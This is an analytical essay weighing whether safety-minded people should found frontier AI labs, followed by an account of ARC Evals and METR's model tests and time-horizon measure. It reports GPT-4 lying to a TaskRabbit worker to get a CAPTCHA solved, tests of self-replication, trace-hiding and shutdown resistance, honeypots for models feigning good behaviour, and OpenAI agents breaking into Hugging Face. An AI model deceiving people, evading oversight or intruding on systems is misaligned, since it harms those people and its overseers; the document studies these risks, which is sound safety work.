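The fullest version is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which appeared almost two years after the company's launch. Set out as numbered premises, the case runs like this:

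1. Useful safety research needs the most capable models.
2. Researchers outside the companies will not get enough access to those models.
3. A developer that cares about safety and works at the frontier can raise standards across the industry.
4. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not safety-minded people take part.

The claims about research and access depend on each other. If outsiders could study the best models freely, the need to study them would be no reason to found a company. The claim about standards could be true even if all the research happened elsewhere. The claim that someone will build the technology anyway is a response to the worry that joining in makes things worse.

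Safe Superintelligence gave a much thinner case. According to Fortune (2024), Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. Their launch statement describes safety and capabilities as technical problems to work on "in tandem". They want to advance capabilities as fast as they can, provided that safety "always remains ahead". If safety and capability are one engineering problem, people who don't build advanced AI can't make it safe, which would be a very strong version of the first premise. But the founders give no argument for this, and they don't explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead.

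### Research on the most capable models

Anthropic called the need to do safety research on frontier systems "a major reason Anthropic exists". It gave four grounds for this:

- Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and researchers can't make much progress on them without such systems.
- Many safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.
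- Safety methods may behave differently as models grow, so researchers need to follow the change.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it.

The company accepted that small models could in principle have been enough, but didn't believe they were, mainly because large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly and unpredictably as they grow.

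Christiano agreed with much of this and said that work on aligning large models benefits from "some connection to customers and resources", but he took this as a reason for existing labs to have good alignment teams. The four grounds are reasons for somebody to do safety research on frontier models, and a safety team at an existing lab would be enough. Anthropic's founders also needed a reason to think that existing labs would not do this research well enough, and that reason was probably their distrust of OpenAI's leaders.

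Some of the research that Anthropic described in 2023 also used small models. Members of its interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps that people can understand, had begun with vision models and then moved to small language models. There they found a mechanism that seemed to account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. To study deception, the company planned to deliberately train the trait into models too weak to be dangerous and measure how it changed with size. It said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. The work would start with small models and use the frontier model mostly to check whether the trend continued.

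### Access for people outside the companies

Outsiders normally use a commercial model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns the model's answer. Anthropic argued in a footnote that this access is not enough for interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or reinforcement learning (training by reward), so it had to develop systems itself.

That is a fair description of what an API offers, but developers, including Anthropic, choose the terms of access. Anthropic's own decisions therefore partly determine whether this premise is true. In the same document, Anthropic said it planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models. Labs have since given a few outsiders much more access than an API allows.

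The footnote leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, with the whole network open to inspection. In early 2023 such models were far weaker than the best closed ones. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 rattled Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the leading US models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement for Anthropic that month, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that is valuable to researchers. He also wrote that distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier.

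### A worked case: is a model only pretending to behave?

Suppose that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that the computing power used to train the largest models would grow about a thousandfold in five years, or double roughly every six months. At that rate, the newest models would use about 1.6 times as much computing power as those four months behind. Anthropic also estimated that GPT-3 used about 250 times as much as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. Compared with those increases, a model four months behind is nearly as large as the newest one.

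The estimate is rough. It ignores better algorithms, and a distilled model may match another model's answers without working the same way inside. A sudden change could also happen even within a small gap. Still, the estimate greatly weakens the argument that outsiders can't try out methods that only work on large models. Anthropic was already using those methods in 2023, on models much weaker than the open ones of 2026.

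One of the hardest questions in the field is whether a model that passes its safety tests is well behaved or only acting that way for the tests. Researchers sometimes investigate this with honeypots, which are test situations that tempt the model to misbehave when it seems that nobody is watching. How much an outsider can find out depends on what kind of access they have to the model.

With a public interface, a researcher can test a released model on thousands of honeypots and count how often it misbehaves. If it never does, it may be safe or it may have recognized the tests. Telling these two cases apart seemed to Anthropic "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

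With an open-weight model, the researcher can also train the pretence into one copy, leave another copy alone, and compare the networks' internal activity. She can build a detector from the differences and test it on copies where she already knows the answer. She can repeat the experiment on models of different sizes to see whether the detector is less reliable on larger ones. She would have to pay for computing time but would not need to train a frontier model.

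An outside researcher can't run her detector on the newest closed model, because the developer holds the weights. She also can't assume that a detector built for one network will work on another, since different networks may store the same information differently. She can publish the method, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can find out whether that model is pretending.

The table applies the same test to other safety questions.

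| Question | Public interface | Open-weight model, about four months behind | What still needs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are a released model's abilities? | Mostly, though safeguards may block some tests | Yes, for the open model | Tests before release or without safeguards |
| Can users get round a product's safeguards? | Yes | No, because the safeguards belong to the product | Records of how often real users manage it |
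| How does a network represent goals, or recognize tests? | No | Yes | The same work on the newest model |
| Do the rewards used in training cause misbehaviour? | Hardly at all | Partly: researchers can train the model further, but usually can't see how the developer trained it | Records of the original training |
| Does a method of supervision still work as models grow? | Partly | Yes, up to the size of the open models | The most recent step |
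| Do a company's own agents misbehave when staff use them internally? | No | No | All of it |

Outsiders can therefore study most general questions about how models work and how to supervise them, but they can't answer questions about a particular unreleased model or about events inside a company. For example, studying open models would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents were doing when they broke into Hugging Face. The four-month delay before outsiders have a comparable model matters most if a new kind of failure does serious harm during that time.

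Outsiders who use open models also depend on the labs. Some open models are close to the frontier because their developers distill closed models, so a nonprofit researcher can benefit from frontier labs without wanting more such labs. Amodei wants to stop industrial-scale distillation because he thinks it helps the Chinese state. If he succeeded, the gap between open and closed models would probably grow, and outsiders would have a weaker alternative to building their own.

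### Raising standards from the frontier

Anthropic expected to influence other developers. It planned to commit publicly to developing models above a certain capability only if they met safety standards. It also hoped to show that alignment research makes models more valuable to customers, which would give other developers a commercial reason to invest in that research. And it thought safety research wasn't enough without an organization that knew how to put new findings into real systems quickly. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a path for policymakers to manage AI risks "across the industry, worldwide".

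The value of this work depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and Anthropic described three possibilities. If existing techniques are nearly sufficient, catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and its work mostly brings the benefits of AI sooner. If alignment is difficult but possible, Anthropic contributes mainly by finding safe ways to train powerful systems and spreading them to others. If alignment is practically impossible, its job is to gather evidence of that and "sound the alarm" so that the world can stop the development of dangerous systems.

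The most direct evidence on whether a lab can set standards for its competitors is mixed. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was the kind of commitment it had promised, but its founders had wanted a third party to develop the idea so that rivals would adopt it. Anthropic therefore relied partly on an outsider to set standards, although one argument for building frontier models is that it lets a lab do this itself. A company can also change a rule it set for itself.

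Brundage raised another difficulty when he left OpenAI. Companies can't easily verify how safe their competitors are, so, he said, "people assume others are going to cut corners to gain an advantage". A careful developer has little influence if its rivals don't believe it is careful. Brundage thought good staff could make a lab more careful, but people outside the company would still need proof.

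Hoping to influence other developers also assumes that a careful developer has something worth copying. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026) quoted a researcher who believed that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, and was "not clearly on track to". Anthropic can still have better safeguards than its competitors, but a good example set with today's models won't be enough if nobody knows how to align much more powerful ones.

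### "If powerful AI is coming regardless"

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". A Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, quoted a blunter passage, apparently Anthropic's own, that describes the company's position as "a calculated bet". According to the passage, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The commenter was mocking the idea because Anthropic also works with the US military.

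Even if powerful AI is inevitable, that is a reason for safety-minded people to build it only if they would be more careful than other developers and would take the place of a less careful one. If their company only adds a competitor, the existing developers remain and face one more rival.

People have made the case for building their own models before. According to Windows Central, Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's founders wanted it to be a "countervailing force" that would do things right and keep power from concentrating in the hands of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Amodei's group then left OpenAI to do things right at Anthropic, and Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence. Every founder may have been sincere, but there are now four developers (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence), and none has replaced another.

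Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thought that his former colleagues understood the stakes but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly. In a statement quoted by Calcalist, he called accepting the race "a hubristic gamble". He wrote that trying to solve alignment at high speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Benton objected that this is "technology that we are choosing to build".

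Amodei doesn't treat the future as fixed either. In his July 2026 statement he argued that China can't build more powerful models than the US without US chips, and that governments should therefore stop the sale and smuggling of those chips. He also wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, and thought China might cooperate on preventing AI-designed biological weapons. Anyone who supports these measures must think governments can affect who builds powerful AI and on what terms. The argument that "someone will build it anyway" is defensible only in a narrower form, which is that one group can't prevent the technology simply by declining to build it. That is hard to dispute, but it is an equally good reason to spend one's career getting governments to act.

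### The case against building

No nonprofit founder published a full argument against founding a frontier lab. Its parts come from several people, and the numbering continues from the first list:

5. Another frontier developer adds to racing.
6. A company that lives on revenue from its models will judge their risks too leniently.
7. People who work for a developer can't be fully credible witnesses about its dangers.
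8. Theory, forecasting and auditing need little computing power, so people who do this work don't need a developer of their own.

### Racing, and Christiano's view of acceleration

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable. After training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, it kept the model for safety research and began to release Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

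This kind of restraint weakens as competitors catch up, because each new release by a rival makes it easier to justify one's own. By 2026 Anthropic was no longer following the leaders. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the most important race in AI was between OpenAI and Anthropic. The worry that a safety-minded developer would become a leading competitor has come true, although OpenAI might have raced just as hard against Google if Anthropic had never existed.

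It would be natural to assume that Christiano avoided founding a lab because he feared this. His answers in spring 2021 suggest otherwise. When he ranked five ways in which his research might turn out to have done harm, the risk that alignment work would hasten dangerous AI came last. His reason for being relaxed has three parts:

- Even if he tried full-time to advance AI, he would be "a small part of that effort".
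- He was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if the field moved faster, which included alignment research.
- He wasn't trying to advance AI in any case.

As a hypothetical example, if his work brought powerful AI forward by a thousandth of the time remaining, the world would lose roughly a thousandth of the alignment work it could otherwise have done. If he also did a hundredth of all alignment research, he would have added ten times what was lost.

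He conceded that the calculation fails if alignment work isn't really helping, but said that in that case he would have "more important reasons not to work on it". One reader objected that people who are right about AI safety are probably right about other things that most AI researchers get wrong, so they could advance the field far out of proportion to their number. The early history of Anthropic supports that objection, since several of its founders worked out the scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size and data, and then led the training of GPT-3.

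Christiano's calculation was about his own research, and it gives a different answer for a frontier lab. Anthropic's founders had played a large part in making models more capable, and their new company would keep training them. His reasoning therefore shows that someone can choose a nonprofit without greatly fearing acceleration, but not that founding a lab is harmless.

Paul Christiano's view had changed by autumn 2023. In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether learning from human feedback, which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT, had brought billions of dollars into AI. Christiano said that slower AI development was on balance "quite good" and that speeding it up was "pretty rough". He still thought that alignment research reduced the risk of an AI takeover by more than enough to offset the harm from speeding up AI.

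He also explained that the earlier calculation had left out the time governments and the public were using to prepare, which faster progress would shorten. If faster progress did harm only by reducing the time for alignment research, that research could never do more harm than good by speeding progress up. He guessed that if developers slowed down by a year, they would later make up half of it or perhaps two-thirds, leaving a net delay of four to six months. In 2023 he thought the delay was worthwhile because policy was finally moving. But he thought a pause would do more harm than good if chip production continued to grow during it.

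Kokotajlo and Benton worry about how competition changes the behaviour of every company in the field. Christiano's 2021 answer doesn't address this, because he was asked how much one researcher changes the field's speed. Benton complains that no frontier lab can put enough effort into safety while the others press ahead. A developer can suffer from that pressure, and pass it on to its rivals, even if it contributes little to the overall speed of progress.

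Kokotajlo is also concerned about theft. In *AI 2027*, China steals a powerful model from a US company, which worsens the race between the two countries. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that such a theft was "quite plausible". If he is right, even a very careful developer may end up supplying a careless one with its model. In his sequel, *AI 2040*, the United States and China are extremely open with each other about AI research, according to the host's summary on Lawfare's podcast. The openness is meant to prevent racing, and governments carry out most of the plan.

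Benton said he left Anthropic for METR partly because of competition between the companies, while Kokotajlo said he resigned because he had lost confidence in OpenAI. Their views on racing make a much stronger case against founding a lab than anything Christiano said in 2021, though neither was explaining why he had not founded one.

### Revenue

Commercial pressure sometimes encourages safety. Anthropic argued that alignment methods are often "economically valuable", since customers prefer models that are honest and follow instructions. Brundage agreed that commercial incentives encourage safety in some ways, but thought it would be irresponsible to rely on them for risks that are new, ambiguous, spread over many people, or unlikely but very severe. A company whose chatbot insults customers loses sales within days, but a small chance of losing control of a future system costs the company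 no money until control is lost, and most of the harm would then fall on other people.

Safe Superintelligence's founders evidently take commercial pressure seriously, because they designed the company to limit it. They planned no product before superintelligence, and said that their business model would insulate safety, security and progress from "short-term commercial pressures". This frees them from having to ship something every quarter, but their investors presumably still want a return. They also still face competition, since a company that intends to advance as fast as possible will be watching its rivals.

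Christiano had a deeper objection in 2023. He thought it made sense for companies to build and sell AI systems if they remain tools. If they become something more like new minds, he considered an ordinary technology company the wrong kind of organization to create them, and thought it unreasonable to create them for profit. He also didn't want Anthropic to decide on its own when to hand control of the future to AI systems. Yet he was then a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Patel said would eventually choose most of the company's directors. Apparently he thought a developer with outside people on its governing bodies was worth having, or at least worth trying to improve.

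### Credibility

A dispute in July 2026 illustrated Brundage's argument that people discount warnings from industry. Amodei had said for years that powerful open-weight models could be dangerous, because developers can't easily put safeguards on them or withdraw them after release. When US officials were reported to be considering restrictions on Chinese models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its own business. Amodei replied that he had never supported a ban and that one would do nothing about the risks that worried him. His argument may be right, but he sells a competing product, so outsiders can't easily separate it from his commercial interest.

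This matters more for Anthropic than for most companies because, if alignment proves impossible, it plans to persuade the world to stop, and part of its audience will suspect it of exaggerating the power of its own products. The company acknowledged a milder form of the problem in 2023, when it wrote that its expectation of rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development". Amodei's answer in 2026 was to use testing to determine how dangerous open models are.

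On the other side, outsiders may be credible but badly informed. In October 2024 Brundage thought this problem was small, because there wasn't "a large gap" between what the labs had and what the public could use. Less than two years later Benton complained that the frontier was "invisible to everyone outside the companies". Brundage was talking about the abilities of models, while Benton also meant how companies use them internally. If Benton is right, independence is not enough, and outside evaluators need to see much more. People who resign, like Benton and Coxon, have some credibility and some inside knowledge for a while, but that knowledge goes out of date.

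### Work that needs little computing power

Anthropic's main doubt about theory was that researchers can't sort through all the possible failures "from the armchair alone". It noted, for example, that researchers had long assumed, on theoretical grounds, that neural networks might get stuck during training at poor solutions known as local minima. This turned out to be much less of an obstacle than expected, while adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network, took researchers by surprise.

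Christiano's best counterexample was the idea that training can produce a system with its own aims, which could do well throughout training whatever those aims were. He named this when a reader asked for the most important thing alignment researchers had learned in ten years. Theorists had described the danger in advance, so he thought people would probably notice it earlier than if they had relied on experiments. He thought a purely experimental approach might miss it altogether. He added that researchers didn't yet understand it well. Anthropic later planned experiments on this kind of failure, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on theory and how much on experiments.

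The company practically conceded that forecasters don't need to build their own models. In another footnote it used trends in computing power, costs and the results of earlier models to estimate a better than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years, and it noted that the underlying facts were "available to anyone". Kokotajlo could therefore make forecasts without a lab, though he would know less about progress inside one. Auditors need access to a company's systems and records, which a lab of their own wouldn't give them.

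This argument applies to only some kinds of work. It fits the work of Christiano, Brundage and Kokotajlo, but Barnes needs other people's frontier models to test. It would not have persuaded Amodei, whose research plan called for experiments at the largest scale.

### Shared and disputed premises

Both groups believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that nobody yet knows how to align systems much more capable than people. They agree that some safety research requires frontier models and that labs need good teams to do it. Both expect competition to push developers towards carelessness, which Anthropic warned about in 2023 in terms similar to Benton's. Both want someone other than the developer to test its models.

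The two sides disagree about how much safety research requires building one's own models. Since 2021, the spread of open-weight models has strengthened the outsiders' case, except on questions about unreleased models and companies' internal conduct. They also disagree about whether a developer's warnings and promises can be believed, and there the evidence favours the outsiders more clearly.

Views on racing do not predict as neatly who chose to build models. Christiano was relaxed about acceleration in 2021 and founded a nonprofit, while Anthropic's founders thought it a serious danger and founded a lab. The two sides differ most over whether a careful new developer makes the race safer or only adds a competitor. Anthropic's influence on other companies' safety policies supports the first view and its place among the leading competitors supports the second, but nobody can observe what the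 industry would have done without it.

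## What the evaluators produced: ARC's evaluation team and METR

Anthropic's founders held that outsiders can't do much of the most useful safety research. METR, which began as Barnes's ARC Evals team, is the best case for checking that view because it has the longest history of the evaluators founded by people who left a lab. It has tested unreleased models, helped design companies' safety policies and produced the best-known chart of AI progress. In 2026 it also investigated what was happening inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

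### The GPT-4 and Claude tests

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave ARC early access to the model and asked for help assessing whether the model might seek power. ARC Evals narrowed this to whether the model could, on its own, copy itself to new computers, acquire money and other resources, and stop people from shutting it down.

GPT-4 could only produce text, so the testers connected it to a simple program that ran the commands it wrote and returned the results. The model could reason in writing before it acted and hand parts of a job to copies of itself. The testers wanted to know whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more and set up further copies. They tried it on component tasks:

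- tricking a particular person into giving up a password
- installing an open-source language model on a new server
- making a sensible high-level plan
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people for small jobs through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs

OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, and ARC could not fine-tune any of them. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, OpenAI reported a preliminary finding that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating themselves and acquiring resources. It also acknowledged that these versions had been held back by shorter memory for text and weaker problem solving, and that the released version was better at both. ARC would have to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

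The best-known part of the system card describes a test in which GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The model messaged a TaskRabbit worker, who asked whether it was a robot. It reasoned in writing that it should not reveal this, then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had no good tool for browsing the web, so a researcher acted as the browser and carried out the model's commands, though the story is often retold as if GPT-4 had acted alone. The model came up with the lie, but the episode doesn't show that it could have hired anyone unaided.

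ARC Evals reached the same overall conclusion about an early version of Anthropic's Claude. Later in 2023, Megan Kinniment and others on the team published a fuller study in which four agents built on the two companies' models attempted 12 tasks and completed only the easiest ones.

These early tests were crude, but they required access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic were competitors, so neither was likely to let the other test its models before release. ARC competed with neither company and could test both GPT-4 and Claude, but only because both companies agreed.

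### From tests to scaling policies

A warning from an evaluator is of little use if the company has not decided how it will respond. In September 2023 ARC Evals published its general answer, the responsible scaling policy, which Christiano had first discussed with Anthropic's co-founders. ARC Evals thought a good policy should cover five things:

- **Limits:** the observations that would show it was unsafe to go on.
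- **Protections:** the security and other measures needed at the current level.
- **Evaluation:** the tests that would give early warning.
- **Response:** what the company will do if a model passes a limit, including whether it is ready to pause.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the company keeps its promises, and how it may change them.

Suppose a company chose the tasks from the GPT-4 test as its warning sign. It might promise that if a model completed half of them, it would not train a larger one until it had better security against theft.

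Anthropic published its first policy the same month and credited ARC Evals (later METR) with originating the framework and helping with the tests for autonomous abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many other developers have since promised to use capability tests to decide what precautions they need. METR was not solely responsible for this, since governments were also pressing companies for such commitments.

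METR later moved from testing models to reviewing the companies' arguments that their models were safe. In 2025 it assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before their release and advised OpenAI on the risk assessment for an open-weight model. It also reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR called the GPT-5 assessment "a big step forward" because it considered whether that model or its near successors could cause a catastrophic loss of control. The 2023 tests had measured only what a model could do at the time of testing.

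### How METR calculates a time horizon

The early tests could show that a model had failed, but not how close it had come or how soon a successor might succeed. METR's answer, published in March 2025, was to express a model's ability as the length of task it can do. The 50% time horizon is the length, measured in the working time of skilled people, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues calculated it as follows:

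1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer could score. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files was a shell script. An hour-long task was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one of the eight-hour tasks was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
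2. They paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks. The final set included more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks the researchers had no usable human times and estimated the length themselves.
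3. They ran each model about eight times on each task and recorded success or failure.
4. They fitted a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line, that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
5. They found the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task in minutes, the curve is

logit(*p*) = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

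Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted separately for each model. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as *p* = σ((log *h* − log *t*) · β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. Taking the logit of both sides gives logit(*p*) = β log *h* − β log *t*, so with base-2 logarithms, *a* is β log₂ *h* and *b* is β.

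For example, a model with *b* = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 240 minutes has *a* = 0.6 × log₂(240) ≈ 4.74. At an 80% chance of success, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is about 1.39, so log₂(*t*) = (4.74 − 1.39)/0.6 ≈ 5.6. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
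| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

Each doubling of the length cuts the odds of success by almost half. The fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical of the models in the 2025 study, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap is wider for at least one later model, Claude Opus 4.6. When METR first added it in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour, which means a *b* of less than 0.4 in the formula. On such a flat curve, the length of a task is a fairly poor guide to whether the model will succeed. The one-hour figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model with a job.

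An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of the same length, which the 50% figure doesn't show. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent works by itself for two hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

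### Results from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The figures below come mainly from METR, and the last comes from a press report of METR's newest results. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and again in November, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
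| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The horizon grew about two hundredfold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every four and a half months on average. In the 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019, and suspected that the doubling time had shortened in 2024. Only six data points supported that suspicion, according to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. With more models and tasks, METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

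Individual figures have been much less stable. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, then at 3 hours and 34 minutes with the new tasks. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, so the table gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours instead of 14.5.

The models had also begun to get too capable for the tests. METR explained in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, but Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones available. METR's confidence interval for that model's task length ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes David Rein of METR warning that "when we say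 the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It also said its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. The paper's full title ends by saying that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

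In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings. At the new rate, that would take seven or eight months, and a model would get there in the first half of 2027. This assumes that the trend continues and that the November figures are about right, and METR's history with long tasks gives reasons to doubt both.

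### Who used the measure

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin collected examples of the chart's influence and argued that it deserved none. The AI Futures Project called the chart the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote that it introduced many people to the idea that AI would matter a great deal. Epoch AI republishes the figures with a short explanation of the method in *METR Time Horizons*.

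Policymakers have also read about this kind of measurement. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced an early update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. They cited a study showing that the length of tasks the best systems finish half the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. They did not name the study, but the measure and figures match METR's.

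The chart's familiar units also let forecasters make testable predictions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster had guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of it passing 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks of the start of the year. The forecaster did not take that figure literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had to guess how long many of them would take people. Still, if GPT-6 Astra's horizon is really a working week, it had reached the top of the forecaster's range by September.

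### Objections to the time horizon

Critics doubted from the start that human working time was a good scale of difficulty, since something that takes a person a long time may be easy for a computer, and the reverse is also common. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care put into the tasks but called the premise flawed. He also thought METR left the qualifications in its technical paper out of its blog and tweets.

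Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, made this objection precise. He re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, while outside that range METR's assumption held up fairly well. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By this analysis, much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within this easier range. This weakens the case for using a single growth rate, but it makes progress since o1 look more impressive.

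Witkin complained that METR's human times came from a small and biased sample of people drawn from its peers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an amateur analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), gives some idea of how much errors in these times matter. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend itself could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

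Kwa and colleagues found a larger difference between people on some of METR's own programming tasks, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take an experienced maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR accepts this and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one a new hire could do in two hours.

The most important criticism is that real work is messier than the tests. METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and they rarely require an agent to work with other people. METR agrees that its tasks are "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor" and says that a model with an eight-hour horizon could not automate all jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks for 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar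 rate on messier and cleaner ones. If the same is true of ordinary work, the measured horizons are too long by a roughly constant factor, but the doubling time is still informative.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is growing, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He writes that at OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. This comparison covers only four months at one company, and Naam acknowledges that Anthropic had not published comparable data. But the data come from actual work, which METR's tests only approximate.

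METR's November update partly addresses the criticism. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called the change welcome and said the field needs much more work of this kind. The models' weakness at these tasks matters for METR's main concern, the automation of AI research, which would require judgement about which research to do.

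### Investigations inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2026 METR published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together when they broke into Hugging Face the month before.

Its investigation of Anthropic was longer. Four METR researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They wanted to find out how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up its research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes their report of 5 November:

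- Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.
- Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, a figure it called very uncertain.
- In informal polls on Slack, the office messaging service, staff guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's time saved doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.
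- METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but had no confidence in that conclusion.

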